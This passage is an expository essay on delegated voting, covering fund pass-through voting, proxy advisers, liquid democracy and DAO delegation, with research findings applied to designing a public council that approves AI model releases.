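| Do not vote | 2 | 2 | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |

Support for following the board has more than doubled in Vanguard's programme since 2023. This doesn't show that investors changed their minds, because most of the 2026 participants were new and Vanguard measures support by assets rather than by number of investors. The programme was meant to let investors bypass a delegate, but some participants are themselves delegates, including nearly 80 sponsors of retirement plans who take part on behalf of more than a million members. Among investors with Vanguard accounts, 38 per cent of those under 30 chose the environmental and social policy, compared with 16 per cent of those aged 62 to 80.

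Investors holding 28 per cent of participating assets chose Vanguard's own policy, so their shares were voted as they would have been anyway. The other 72 per cent came to about $109 billion, which left Vanguard's policy applying to roughly 97 per cent of eligible assets. Whoever writes the default policy in a voluntary scheme will probably control most of the votes.

Choosing a package also does little for an investor who cares about one issue. Someone who wanted to vote for stricter testing of AI models, and had no view on executive pay, would have to find a policy that happened to include votes for stricter testing. BlackRock lets clients with separately managed accounts choose a policy and then override it on particular topics or at particular companies. An AI scheme could usefully copy that feature, since its voters would have far fewer questions to decide.

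### When choice makes the vote worse

Supporters of pass-through voting usually argue that one manager cannot represent investors who disagree. Malenko and Malenko show that giving investors a choice also changes how well informed the vote is. In their model, each investor in a fund either delegates to its manager or votes directly. A proposal has a common value, such as its effect on profits, which nobody knows for certain. It also has a private value that differs between investors, such as how much they care about its environmental effects. The manager has some evidence about the common value, and some investors may too.

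If investors want the same thing, letting them choose whether to delegate their votes to the fund manager gives the best result. Those who know little delegate, and those who know more than the manager vote themselves, so better evidence counts for more. This depends on the choice being voluntary. The INDEX Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2022 and again in 2025, would make passive funds collect voting instructions from their investors. Malenko and Malenko object that such a mandate would force uninformed investors to vote.

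Letting investors choose whether to keep their vote can do harm when they want different things. An investor with strong preferences may keep the vote to express them, even without any evidence about the common value. That investor considers what a worse decision would cost their own holding, but not what it would cost everyone else.

Suppose nine investors have one vote each, and the manager judges the common value correctly 80 per cent of the time. Investors who keep their votes follow preferences unrelated to the common value, so each votes correctly on it half the time. If four investors keep their votes, the manager casts the other five and decides the outcome, which is right 80 per cent of the time. If seven keep their votes, the outcome is right 66 per cent of the time, and if all nine do, 50 per cent.

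Disagreement therefore doesn't always strengthen the case for choice. If moderate investors also develop strong views, so many may keep their votes that everyone would be better off delegating. If only investors at the extremes move further apart, moderates continue to delegate, and the vote can reflect strong preferences while keeping most of the manager's knowledge.

Investors can also delegate too much. If the manager casts a block of 30 votes out of 100 in favour of a proposal, the result is close only when the other 70 votes split about 50 against and 20 in favour. One more investor who delegates could then tip the result towards the manager, even though most of those who voted themselves opposed the proposal. When enough investors have extreme preferences, this effect can make letting investors choose whether to delegate worse than requiring everyone to vote.

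When clients take back their votes, they can also weaken the adviser's incentive to do research. In the earlier example, an adviser with a one in ten chance of changing the result gained $500 a year from careful research. If half its clients take back their votes, the adviser still earns fees on the whole $1 billion, but its smaller block is less likely to decide the result, so research is worth even less to it. Clients then have less reason to trust the adviser, so they take back more votes. In the model, this can continue until nobody delegates and the adviser learns nothing, even though everyone would prefer a well-informed adviser. The damage may be smaller if other shareholders do more research, which they have reason to do once the large block no longer settles the result.

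The distinction between common and private values is useful for AI oversight. Voters who disagree about AI still share an interest in knowing how likely a model is to help with an attack, and a council with access to the tests can judge that better than they can. Voters may differ over how much risk a better medical model is worth, and the council has no special knowledge of that. This is a further reason to let a council decide on individual releases while voters set the level of risk it should accept.

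### Separate teams and mirror voting

Managers have also divided up their own voting. In 2026 Vanguard began using two stewardship teams, one for Vanguard Capital Management and one for Vanguard Portfolio Management. *2026 Global Principles for Benchmark Policies* (Roe and Balic, 2026) explains that one BlackRock team votes for index equity strategies, and BlackRock's *Active Investment Stewardship Annual Report 2025* describes the work of another team.

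Dividing a block of votes reduces its power only if the parts vote differently. If a manager with 10 per cent of a company splits its votes equally between two teams that follow the same policy, the company still faces a 10 per cent block. Georgeson's *Vanguard 2026 Policy update* (2026) describes the same revisions for both of Vanguard's teams, which suggests that they may often agree. State Street went further in 2025 by starting a service for clients who put sustainability first. A dedicated team writes its policy with those clients' input and can vote differently from the rest of the firm.

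Mirror voting is meant to remove the manager's influence altogether by copying the proportions in which others have voted. Daly suggested that some passive managers may want a neutral policy like this because their shares are needed for a quorum. But mirror voting is not always neutral. Suppose a fund owns 20 of a company's 100 shares, and the other owners cast 40 votes for a merger and 30 against, with 10 not voting. The fund adds about 11 votes in favour and 9 against, which keeps the ratio the same. But Delaware law normally requires a majority of all the shares to approve a merger, so the merger passes with 51 votes when it would have failed with 40.

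Mirror voting has a worse effect at a company that a founder controls. Suppose the founder has 60 votes, a fund has 10, and the remaining shareholders vote 24 to 6 against the founder. A fund that copies all the votes cast will give about seven of its ten to the founder, although four fifths of the other independent votes went against him or her. The fund should copy only the independent votes. In a public scheme, officials should also leave mirrored votes out of the quorum, or a tiny turnout would look like full participation.

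### How T. Rowe Price voted for a deal it opposed

All these remedies work only if the delegate's decision reaches the ballot. In the Dell buyout, T. Rowe Price's decision to vote against the deal did not. Its instructions reached ISS correctly in July 2013, but Dell then postponed the meeting three times. After each postponement, T. Rowe's governance specialist checked that the instructions still stood.

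The last postponement also brought a new record date. Laster found that on 4 September the ISS system created a new entry for the meeting, which replaced the old one and deleted its voting instructions. T. Rowe's software filled in the new entry with its default vote in favour. Nobody on T. Rowe's voting team logged in to ISS to check, so T. Rowe voted in favour.

The merger would have passed without the mistake. T. Rowe's clients owned about 31 million of the affected shares, and counting those against the merger would still have left unaffiliated shares in favor by about 703 million to 431 million. But the mistake was expensive. Delaware law lets shareholders who did not vote for a merger ask a court to set a fair price for their shares, and the judge ruled on 11 May 2016 that T. Rowe's clients had lost that right. Shareholder Forum's *T. Rowe Price Shares Ineligible for Appraisal* (2016)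 quotes his view that an investor who uses intermediaries "assumes the risk that the intermediaries will err". Twenty days later, he valued Dell at $17.62 a share, compared with the merger price of $13.75.

Within a week, T. Rowe Price (2016) announced that it would pay its clients up to about $194 million from its own cash. The difference in price accounted for about $120 million of this, and the rest was mostly interest. Hoffman and Krouse (2016) reported that Dell would pay T. Rowe about $25 million in a settlement, and that T. Rowe agreed not to appeal. T. Rowe Price (2017) recorded a final charge of $166.2 million and a $100 million recovery from insurance, and T. Rowe Price's *Annual Report 2017* recorded another $50 million from insurers. T. Rowe's shareholders therefore bore only about $16 million before tax. In December 2017 the Delaware Supreme Court overturned the $17.62 valuation,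 so the clients may well have received more than they would have if T. Rowe had voted correctly.

T. Rowe's quick payment supports the argument that advisers act responsibly to protect their reputations. But this loss had a known size and known victims, and a court had just described how it happened. An adviser that votes for a bad merger because nobody on its staff studied the deal will rarely face the same pressure.

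The same error could happen in AI oversight if a developer withdrew a release, changed the model and submitted it again. The voting system might replace the council's earlier refusal with a standing approval. Each new submission should therefore count as unapproved until the council signs it. A mistaken approval could be much harder to repair than T. Rowe Price's mistaken vote, because it would be harder to compensate people for an attack on their hospital than for a low share price.

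### Which duties would carry over to AI oversight

A body voting for people affected by AI could adopt several of the duties in Rule 206(4)-6 with few changes. It would state in advance, in a written policy, what evidence would lead it to refuse a release, and outsiders could later compare its votes with the policy. It would also have to handle conflicts of interest, although disclosure would not be enough for members who might later want a job at the developer. Public reporting would carry over too, and if the body published its votes and reasons after six months, outsiders would learn more than they do from Form N-PX.

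The duty to act in the client's best interest is harder to apply to AI oversight. State Street can define its aim as protecting the long-term economic value of its clients' investments, but the people affected by an AI model have no such shared aim. The charter would have to state one, such as preventing severe harm to people outside the company while taking account of the model's benefits to them. The SEC's "reasonable inquiry into the client's objectives", which Daly recommends to advisers, would then mean asking a wide sample of those people how they weigh preventing harm against the benefits before writing the policy.

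An adviser's freedom to narrow its role rests on a contract with a client who can refuse. People affected by AI sign no such contract, so a body overseeing AI developers should not have that freedom. If it could abstain from difficult votes, it might do so whenever it was busy or under pressure. An abstention would block a release that needs the body's consent, but it would let through a release that goes ahead unless someone objects, as under OpenAI's arrangement with its safety committee. The charter should specify which releases the body must decide and require a recorded vote on each. It should also let someone outside the developer, such as a state attorney general, enforce these duties, because there would be no client to complain to the SEC.

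Even a fee that rises by $5,000 gives an adviser some stake in its clients' gains. An AI oversight body would have no such fee, and if the developer set its budget each year, its members would have a reason to avoid votes the developer disliked. A levy on several developers, fixed for some years and unaffected by how the body votes, would remove that pressure. The levy would not reward good work, so members would still need a reputation to protect or an election to win.

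People affected by AI could not switch to another overseer the way PME moved its money away from BlackRock. The right to recall council members is the nearest substitute, but it works only if someone is watching them. About one in 43 eligible Vanguard investors chose a voting policy, so it would be unwise to expect the general public to study a council's record. Hospital associations, unions and consumer groups could employ people to do so. The scheme should give these groups early access to the council's votes and reasons, and let them start a recall petition.

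## Letting voters choose delegates without giving one delegate too much

Outside voters could give their votes to a hospital association, a union or anyone else they trust, instead of voting themselves. These delegates may be better informed, but whether delegating improves on direct voting depends largely on how many votes end up with the same delegate.

Under one-step delegation, the delegate must cast the vote or let it lapse, while transitive delegation also lets the delegate pass it on. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, then C has three votes, as *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations* (2021) illustrates. Liquid democracy combines transitive delegation with the freedom to vote directly on any question. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) traces the idea to an 1884 book by Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll), who proposed letting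 election candidates pass their votes to one another.

### Why 101 amateurs can beat one expert

A theorem published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet shows how a crowd can be more reliable than its best member. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with one correct answer, each is right 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right about 98 per cent of the time, because it is wrong only if at least 51 people make the same mistake. If all 101 instead give their votes to one delegate who is right 70 per cent of the time, the risk of error rises from about 2 per cent to 30 per cent.

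Several delegates are right more often than one. Eleven delegates of the same quality, with equal numbers of votes, would be right about 92 per cent of the time. About two dozen would be needed to match the original 101 voters.

*Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Condorcet's result concerns majority votes between two options and depends on the voters being independent and competent, meaning right more than half the time. If voters are usually wrong, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann, who wrote the entry, also identify a deeper assumption, that one option is objectively correct. The theorem may therefore not apply to how much risk people should accept. On that question, voters need a delegate who shares their values more than they need one who is well informed.

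The assumption that voters judge independently is the one most likely to fail in AI oversight, because many voters would rely on the same few documents. Suppose the developer's summary of its tests is misleading one time in ten, and each voter is then right only 40 per cent of the time. If each voter is otherwise right about 62 per cent of the time, the average is still 60 per cent, but the majority of 101 voters is right about 90 per cent of the time instead of 98. A million voters would do no better, because a misleading summary would still mislead most of them.

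Delegation also makes voters' errors correlated, because when a delegate is wrong, everyone who chose that delegate is wrong too. In the table's example, one of the 101 voters is an expert who is right 70 per cent of the time, and the others are each right 60 per cent of the time.

| Votes the expert casts | People voting for themselves | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 98% |
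| 5 | 96 | 97% |
| 11 | 90 | 93% |
| 21 | 80 | 79% |
| 51 | 50 | 70% |

An expert with a fifth of the votes has more influence over the result than it might seem. When the expert is wrong, the other 80 people must cast 51 correct votes to reach the right decision, and they do so less than a third of the time.

Even voters who are only guessing may make the group less accurate by delegating to the same person. If 20 of the 101 voters are guessing, the group is right about 95 per cent of the time when those 20 vote and 97 per cent when they abstain. If all 20 delegate to the expert, the group is right 79 per cent of the time.

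### An impossibility result and a reply

Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, asked whether a better rule for delegating could avoid this danger. In their model, voters delegate only to people they know who are more likely to be right than they are. A rule is "local" if each voter's choice depends only on which people that voter knows and which of them are more competent. They proved that no local rule can both make some large groups clearly more accurate than they would be under direct voting and ensure that any loss of accuracy, compared with direct voting, shrinks towards zero as groups grow.

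In their simplest example, the voters all know one person, who is right four times in five, while each of them is right two times in three. As the group grows, direct voting becomes almost certain to give the right answer. If they all delegate to that person, the group is right only four times in five, however large it is, even though each voter has chosen someone more accurate than themselves.

The proof shows that voters cannot avoid this through refinements such as delegating only when they know several suitable people. Under any rule that sometimes helps, voters must delegate in some situation, for example when they know exactly two people more competent than themselves. Kahng and colleagues construct a large group in which many voters are in that situation and all know the same two people. Direct voting reliably gives the right answer in this group, but only because those voters each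 contribute an independent judgement. Once enough of them delegate, the group errs whenever both delegates do, which happens one time in 16 if each delegate is right 75 per cent of the time.

A central coordinator can avoid the problem by capping the number of votes each delegate receives, provided that no voter is almost certain to be right or wrong. The proof requires the cap to grow more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of the number of voters, which is about 3.7 for a million voters. The theorem concerns how the cap grows, not its exact size, so this figure doesn't mean that delegates should hold only three votes. But the theorem provides no guarantee for a cap set at a fixed percentage of the electorate, which a practical scheme would probably use.

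Procaccia was also one of the researchers who later defended liquid democracy. Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, assumed that voters could delegate to anyone, not just to people in their own social network. They proved that delegation can then help without doing serious harm under three patterns of behaviour:

- Voters delegate with a fixed probability, and only to someone more competent.
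- Less competent voters are more likely to delegate, but they choose their delegates at random.
- Voters delegate with a fixed probability and favour more competent delegates, without always choosing one.

The proofs work because delegation in these models raises average competence by a definite amount, while the largest delegate's share of the votes shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. In the second and third patterns, no delegate's total grows faster than the logarithm of the number of voters. When delegations form a loop, as when A delegates to B and B to A, the models count the votes caught in it as wrong, so the result does not depend on ignoring loops.

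The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that delegation is safe when nobody collects too many votes, but they differ over whether voters left to themselves will spread their votes widely enough. Real voters would often choose a delegate for being famous, which nobody does in the models of Halpern and colleagues, so their defence of delegation depends on evidence about how people actually delegate.

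### How often people delegate in experiments

*Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022; revised June 2026) proves that a group with known experts can always do better with some delegation than with ordinary majority voting. It then tests whether people delegate the right amount.

In their first experiment, 300 participants, mostly students, met over Zoom in groups of five with one expert or groups of 15 with three. A computer put a prize in one of two boxes and gave each person a hint about which one. The experts' hints were right 70 per cent of the time and everyone else's between 50 and 70 per cent. Participants knew how reliable their own hint was. In some rounds, non-experts could vote or delegate to an expert, whom the computer picked at random. In others, they could vote or abstain.

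In the groups of five, the best strategy was for participants to delegate only when their hint was less than about 54 per cent reliable, or about 22 per cent of the time. In the groups of 15, the best rate was about 16 per cent. Participants delegated two to three and a half times as often as the best strategy required, but abstained about as often as they should have.

Even perfect delegation would have raised accuracy only from 71.7 to 73.1 per cent in groups of five and from 83.2 to 84.3 per cent in groups of 15. In practice, groups that could delegate did worse than majority voting in three of four comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers therefore simulated the experiment 100,000 times by resampling their data, and compared the two methods only on decisions where they disagreed. Majority voting was right more often in 70 per cent of the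 simulations for groups of five and 67 per cent for groups of 15. Abstention, by contrast, beat majority voting in most simulations.

People may have delegated too much because they compared only their own hint with the expert's. Someone whose hint is 55 per cent reliable sees that the expert's is 70 per cent reliable and hands over the vote. This would be sensible if only the two of them were involved, but it ignores what the group loses when many people do the same.

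A second experiment, with 550 people recruited online, gave participants no such percentages to compare. They watched 300 moving dots for one second and judged whether some were drifting left or right. The experts were the people who had recently done best at the task. Participants again delegated much more often than they abstained. Majority voting was more accurate than delegation in groups of five, 15 and 125, although only one group of 125 tested each method.

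In the smaller groups, these experts had only a small advantage in the dot task, where they were right about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for everyone else. People who have studied a developer's confidential test results might have a much larger advantage over the public. Mooers and colleagues calculated that in a group of five whose expert is right 90 per cent of the time, the best use of delegation would make the group 14 per cent more likely to be right than majority voting would. But the best use of abstention would achieve almost exactly the same gain without giving the expert any extra votes.

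### Who ends up with the votes

The German Pirate Party ran what was then the largest online system of this kind, using software called LiquidFeedback. Each member had one vote, which they could delegate for everything, for one subject area or for a single issue, and take back at any time. Kling and colleagues analysed the system's records from August 2010 to November 2013, which covered 13,836 registered users and 499,009 votes.

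Most members held no delegated votes, while a few "super-voters" held many, and the inequality grew over time. Kahng and colleagues cite a report in *Der Spiegel* that one linguistics professor had gathered so many delegated votes that his "vote was like a decree". Members began to question whether the system was democratic, and many stopped using it.

Super-voters who could reverse a result did so only about a third of the time, and 84.9 per cent of the outcomes would have been the same without any delegated votes. Kling and colleagues attribute this restraint to careful choice of delegates, public voting and the threat of immediate recall, but they did not test those explanations, and they warn that the restraint might not last.

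Restraint also has a drawback. The more votes delegates held, the more often they sided with the majority of individual members, perhaps because they felt pressure not to block a popular proposal alone. A delegate who follows the majority is unlikely to abuse power but adds no expertise to the decision. An AI overseer would be most useful when a popular release was dangerous, and it would then have to oppose the majority.

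Votes are far more concentrated in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which manage software and money through a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Members vote with tokens and, in many DAOs, can delegate those votes. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, studied 54 DAOs and had data on individual delegates for 52. In the median organisation, the largest delegate held about 42 per cent of the delegated votes and the ten largest held 98 per cent. Among organisations where the researchers could check the quorum, about two thirds had a delegate who could meet it alone. The researchers note that this does not show that anyone has captured these organisations.

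Counting delegates can also make power look more dispersed than it is. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) reports that 16 delegates together had more than half of the delegated votes at Uniswap, which runs a cryptocurrency exchange. But *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) found that a16z, an early investor in Uniswap, had delegated votes to allies who generally voted the same way. Small token holders who chose one of these apparently independent delegates may have unknowingly strengthened a16z's control.

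Low participation makes concentration worse. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 DAOs, 36 of which required holders to register tokens before voting. In 32 of these, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens. At ENS, which manages names for blockchain addresses, they had registered about 11 per cent, so someone could hold half of the registered votes with less than 6 per cent of the eligible tokens.

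Hall and Miyazaki, whose research PolicyEd summarises, found that holders had delegated only 17 per cent of voting power and that delegates took part in about a third of votes. Small holders were more likely to delegate than large ones, which is some evidence that delegation can give small holders a voice.

DAO tokens are for sale, so some of this concentration probably comes from wealth rather than voters' choices. An AI oversight scheme with one vote per person would remove that cause. But super-voters still emerged in the Pirate Party, where every member had one vote. A designer should therefore expect a few delegates to attract many of the votes, much as a few fund managers already vote on behalf of most savers.

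### Limits on delegation and what they cost

The simplest limit is to ban delegates from passing on the votes they receive. Voters would always know who was casting their vote, and votes could not get caught in loops. But the ban would do little to prevent concentration, because many voters could still choose the same delegate directly, as they do in Kahng and colleagues' example of a person whom everyone knows.

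Banning delegates from passing votes on would also waste any vote a delegate failed to use. Voters could reduce this waste by ranking several delegates, so that their vote goes to the next one if the first is absent. If each delegate takes part in a third of votes, as in Hall and Miyazaki's data, and their absences are independent, at least one of three listed delegates would vote about 70 per cent of the time. The real gain would probably be smaller, because delegates tend to skip the same dull questions. A ranked list still seems better than letting delegates pass votes on, since the voter has chosen every name on it.

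A cap on each delegate's share of the vote directly limits how much one delegate's mistake can matter. With a cap of 5 per cent of the votes cast, at least 11 delegates would have to agree to form a majority. The cap must be a percentage of votes cast, not of registered voters. If it were 5 per cent of a million registered voters and only 100,000 took part, directly or through delegates, a single delegate could still cast half the votes.

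A cap on votes cast can disenfranchise people who choose a popular delegate. Suppose a delegate holds 50,000 votes and everyone else casts another 50,000. To limit the delegate to 5 per cent of the votes counted, the inspector would have to discard all but about 2,600 of the delegate's votes. Sending the surplus to voters' second choices would be fairer. Halpern and colleagues describe such a proposal, in which voters name several acceptable delegates and a central planner assigns the votes to keep the largest total low. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) similarly aims to adapt the process so that more voices count.

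Redistribution requires a trusted registry that records everyone's choices, and some voters would get a delegate who knows less than their favourite. A group could also evade the cap by dividing its votes among allies, as the Uniswap investor's network suggests. Delegates would therefore have to disclose who funds and employs them, and an independent referee would have to apply a single cap to the combined votes of delegates under common control.

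**Expiry** takes votes away from delegates whose supporters have forgotten them, but many people who are still satisfied won't renew either. If delegations expired every year and 60 per cent of voters renewed each time, about 22 per cent of the original delegations would remain after three renewals. Large organisations could send their supporters reminders, so short terms would favour them over individual experts. A three-year limit, which is Delaware's default for ordinary proxies, would lose fewer voters. A delegation could end sooner if the delegate missed several votes in a row.

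Being able to recall a delegate matters most when new evidence arrives after voters have chosen. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) models voters who delegate before a public report, such as a security audit, and whose delegates vote after it. It shows that choosing the delegate with the best average record can make the group's decision worse.

Suppose ordinary voters are right 55 per cent of the time whether or not the report is accurate, while their possible delegates are right 90 per cent of the time when it is accurate and 40 per cent when it is misleading. If accurate and misleading reports are equally likely, the delegates are right 65 per cent of the time on average. Yet a large group of these delegates would be wrong whenever the report was misleading, which is half the time, while a large group of ordinary voters would almost always be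 right. One remedy Gilbert and colleagues analyse is to delegate only to people who are right more often than ordinary voters in both situations, although there may be few of them.

Before a vote on a safety policy, a developer could publish the relevant evidence and then give voters ten days to change delegates or vote themselves. This would slow decisions, and the developer could use those days to advertise against a sceptical delegate. Letting voters override a delegate on one question, as some BlackRock clients can override their chosen policy, would reduce the damage from a short campaign. The ten-day period could not work for a council's confidential decisions on individual releases, because voters would see the evidence too late.

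**Public voting records** help voters decide when to recall a delegate. LiquidFeedback published every member's votes under a pseudonym, which ended the secret ballot for everyone. An AI scheme could publish only delegates' votes and keep all others secret. Delegates would still face more pressure, and anyone who had bribed one could check how that delegate voted. Publishing the votes only after the ballot closes would at least prevent delegates from copying one another. Someone who votes on behalf of a few relatives should not be exposed in this way, so the rule could apply only to delegates who hold at least, say, 100 delegated votes.

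**An easy way to abstain** would suit people who have no view and no delegate they trust. Abstaining would leave the decision to better-informed voters, as it did in the experiments, only if the scheme counted just the votes for and against. Under Delaware's default rule for most proposals, abstentions would instead count as votes against. If only votes for and against counted, a small faction could win, so the scheme would still need a minimum number of votes on the winning side.

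## Taking advice on how to vote

Delegates usually depend on someone else's research, whether they are a fund with thousands of proposals to vote on or a council with one dangerous model to assess. Investors buy most of this research from two proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis. Neither firm owns the shares its clients vote, but a recommendation from ISS can move about a quarter of the votes on executive pay. An adviser to the overseers of an AI developer could gain similar influence for similar reasons.

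### How a recommendation becomes a vote

A proxy adviser sets a policy on common questions such as executive pay and updates it each year. Its analysts apply the policy to each company's ballot and send clients a report with a recommendation on every item and the reasons for it. *Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2016) reports that ISS covers almost 40,000 meetings worldwide and has more than 1,600 institutional clients.

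Advisers call their standard policy the benchmark, and a small change to it can affect votes at many companies. ISS used to support most shareholder proposals on diversity, political contributions, human rights and climate change. For 2026 it began judging each one separately, as Gerber, Gonzalez-Sussman and colleagues explain in *White House Executive Order Aims To Restrict the Influence of Proxy Advisory Firms*.

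Clients who dislike the benchmark can ask for recommendations based on their own policy. Goodwin, in *AI and the Future of Proxy Research*, describes writing such a policy as slow and expensive, with a lot of back-and-forth between the investor and its suppliers. Goodwin co-founded Tumelo, which sells software for this work, but the complaint is plausible. A large investor may vote at 6,000 meetings in a season, which would be more than 90 every working day if the season lasted 13 weeks.

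Many investors therefore let software fill in their ballots, as T. Rowe Price did in the Dell buyout. T. Rowe's software followed the firm's own policies, but other investors automatically follow the adviser's recommendations, a practice known as robo-voting. Investors can still change any vote before the deadline if someone notices that it needs changing.

### Why two firms hold most of the market

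*The Big Thumb on the Scale* (2018) reports that institutions owned 70 per cent of the shares in US public companies and voted 91 per cent of them, while individuals voted only 29 per cent of theirs. Institutions therefore cast about 88 per cent of all votes, and most held shares in too many companies to study each ballot, which helps to explain the demand for advice. The SEC's 2003 rule on advisers' voting duties also gave institutions a legal reason to buy research, and they had more questions to research after Congress made pay votes mandatory in 2011.

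The proxy advice business favours large firms because studying a ballot costs about the same whether an adviser sells the report to one client or a thousand. A small competitor must therefore charge more or do less research. In 2016 Malenko and Malenko put ISS's share of the market at 61 per cent and Glass Lewis's at 36 per cent, measured by their clients' equity assets.

ISS also sells consulting services to companies, including some whose shareholders it advises. A company might buy consulting in the hope of getting a favourable recommendation or avoiding an unfavourable one, and clients cannot easily tell whether this happens. Glass Lewis had a different conflict when Malenko and Malenko wrote, because one of Canada's largest pension funds owned it and had its own views on how companies should behave. In 2014 the SEC's staff told advisers to disclose such conflicts to their clients, but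 many people in the market wanted advisers to disclose them to the public as well.

More competition would not necessarily improve the advice. *How Proxy Adviser Competition Affects the Quality of Advice* (2024) presents a model in which competition lowers prices and drives out careless advisers, but also leads firms to slant their advice in different directions. In the model in *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025), competing firms instead tailor their advice to the average investor, which can also distort the vote. Suppose that, of ten investors with equal holdings, seven care only about profit and three give equal weight to social goals and profit. The average weight on social goals is then 15 per cent, so the advice might favour a proposal that the seven would reject if they had studied it themselves.

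### Measuring how many votes a recommendation moves

Shareholders are much less likely to support a proposal that ISS opposes, but that doesn't prove that ISS changed their minds. If a company doubles its chief executive's pay after a terrible year, ISS and the shareholders may object independently. A simple comparison of votes would then overstate ISS's effect. ISS has made this argument to regulators who worry about its influence.

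Malenko and Shen (2018) sent the SEC a study, first published in 2016, that avoids the problem. It covers say-on-pay votes, which are advisory shareholder votes on executives' pay. In 2010 and 2011, ISS compared each company's one-year and three-year shareholder returns with the medians for its industry. If both were below the median, ISS examined the pay plan in depth. Otherwise it usually approved the plan without doing so.

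Companies that just missed the cutoff are very similar to those that just cleared it, and which side a company falls on is largely luck. But ISS treated the two groups differently, so Malenko and Shen could attribute any sudden change in shareholder support at the cutoff to ISS. This method is called regression discontinuity. They had data on 2,020 pay votes at 1,932 companies, and their main comparison used the 403 votes at companies within five percentage points of the cutoff.

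On their graph, companies just below the cutoff are about 20 percentage points more likely to get a negative recommendation than companies just above it, and average support is about 5 points lower. If only one company in five gets a different recommendation, support at that company must fall by about 25 points to lower the average by 5. The full statistical estimate is also about 25 points. In 2012, after ISS had dropped the rule, support no longer changed suddenly at the cutoff, so shareholders were probably not using the same cutoff themselves.

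Here the simple comparison would have been about right. Pay plans that ISS supported received an average of 93.2 per cent of the vote, and those it opposed 68.9 per cent. Malenko and Shen suggest that large, long-term shareholders study the particular company while ISS applies general rules, so the two have little tendency to object to the same plans.

Other estimates vary widely. One earlier study put ISS's influence at 6 to 10 per cent of the vote, assuming that individual investors vote as institutions would if ISS did not exist. Another gave a wider range of 5.7 to 25 per cent. A study of director elections from about the same time as Malenko and Shen's also put it at 25 per cent. Malenko and Shen's estimate strictly applies only to pay votes near the cutoff in 2010 and 2011, although the simple gap in voting support between plans that ISS supported and those it opposed stayed between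 25 and 29 points in other years.

A negative recommendation rarely defeats a pay plan. Of the 256 plans that ISS opposed, 227 still passed. But boards often respond to opposition well short of a majority. More than 70 per cent of US companies that had at least 30 per cent of the vote go against their pay policies changed them. ISS may recommend voting against directors who respond inadequately when support falls below 70 per cent. A negative recommendation would reduce support for a plan from 93 per cent to about 68 per cent, just below that threshold.

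It is harder to tell how many funds follow ISS automatically. A high rate of agreement is poor evidence of this, because ISS supported 87 per cent of the pay plans in this sample. A fund that approved every plan without reading the plan or the advice would have agreed with ISS just as often. A better test is how a fund votes when ISS and management disagree.

Malenko and Shen found that ISS had more influence at companies with many institutional investors that held small stakes or traded often. Such investors gain little from doing their own research. *The real effects of proxy advisors on the firm* measures influence by how often a company's shareholders have followed advisers in the past. Recommendations had a larger effect on both votes and company policies at companies whose shareholders had followed them more often.

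### When good advice makes the group worse

Even accurate and unbiased advice can lead to worse decisions. In Malenko and Malenko's model, each shareholder has one vote on a proposal that is equally likely to raise or lower the company's value. Shareholders can pay for their own research, buy the adviser's recommendation or guess. Those who do their own research make independent mistakes, but those who buy the recommendation all make the same mistake when the adviser is wrong.

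The paper's main example has 35 shareholders. Private research gives a shareholder a 65 per cent chance of being right and costs 1.5 per cent of what that shareholder could gain or lose from the proposal. The research can affect the outcome only if the other 34 votes are tied. Without an adviser, about 45 per cent of shareholders do research, and the chance of a tie is then about 10 per cent. Research makes a shareholder 15 percentage points more likely to vote correctly than guessing would, so its expected benefit is a tenth of 15, or about 1.5 per cent of the amount at stake, which just covers its cost.

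Now suppose an adviser enters the market and sets the fee that brings in the most money. The table follows from their formulas.

| How often the adviser is right | Shareholders who buy the advice | Shareholders who do research | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | None | 45% | 79% |
| 75% | 21% | None | 70% |
| 92% | 17% | None | 79% |
| 100% | 17% | None | 84% |

An adviser who is right 75 per cent of the time is better informed than any single shareholder, but the group makes worse decisions with the adviser than without. Each shareholder compares the quality and price of the advice with those of private research, and has no reason to consider that the group loses an independent opinion when they choose the advice. The adviser sets the fee just low enough to make the advice better value than private research. The adviser must be right about 92 per cent of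 the time for the group to do as well as it did without advice. If private research cost half as much, no adviser would improve the decision, however accurate.

Even with a perfect adviser, the majority is wrong 16 per cent of the time, because the adviser earns more by selling to a few shareholders at a high price and the rest guess. The published version of *Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2019) summarises the result as too much reliance on poor advice and too little use of precise advice. If the advice were almost free, nearly everyone would buy it and the group would be about as accurate as the adviser, which would be an improvement if the adviser were right more than 79 per cent of the time. A less accurate adviser would do the least harm if its price were so high that nobody bought the advice.

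Publishing an adviser's track record can also backfire. Suppose an adviser's recommendations are worthless half the time and 70 per cent accurate the other half. Shareholders who can't tell when the advice is good mostly do their own research, and the majority is right almost as often as it would be without an adviser. If they can tell, they stop doing research whenever the advice is 70 per cent accurate, and in those cases the majority is right only about 67 per cent of the time.

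This result depends on shareholders doing some research when no adviser exists. If they would otherwise all guess, any informative advice helps. Most members of the public would do no research on a model release, so a decent evaluator would probably help them. The danger is greater among expert delegates. A hospital association, for example, might cancel its own security tests because a well-known evaluator has already published a verdict.

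Buechel (2026) is more optimistic in *When Do Proxy Advisors Improve Corporate Decisions*. In this model, the board knows at least as much as any single shareholder, and shareholders can see the adviser's recommendation before they decide whether to do research. Without an adviser, they approve what the board proposes. If there is an adviser and it disagrees with the board, some shareholders may investigate. The adviser can therefore be useful even to shareholders who don't trust it to decide how they should vote.

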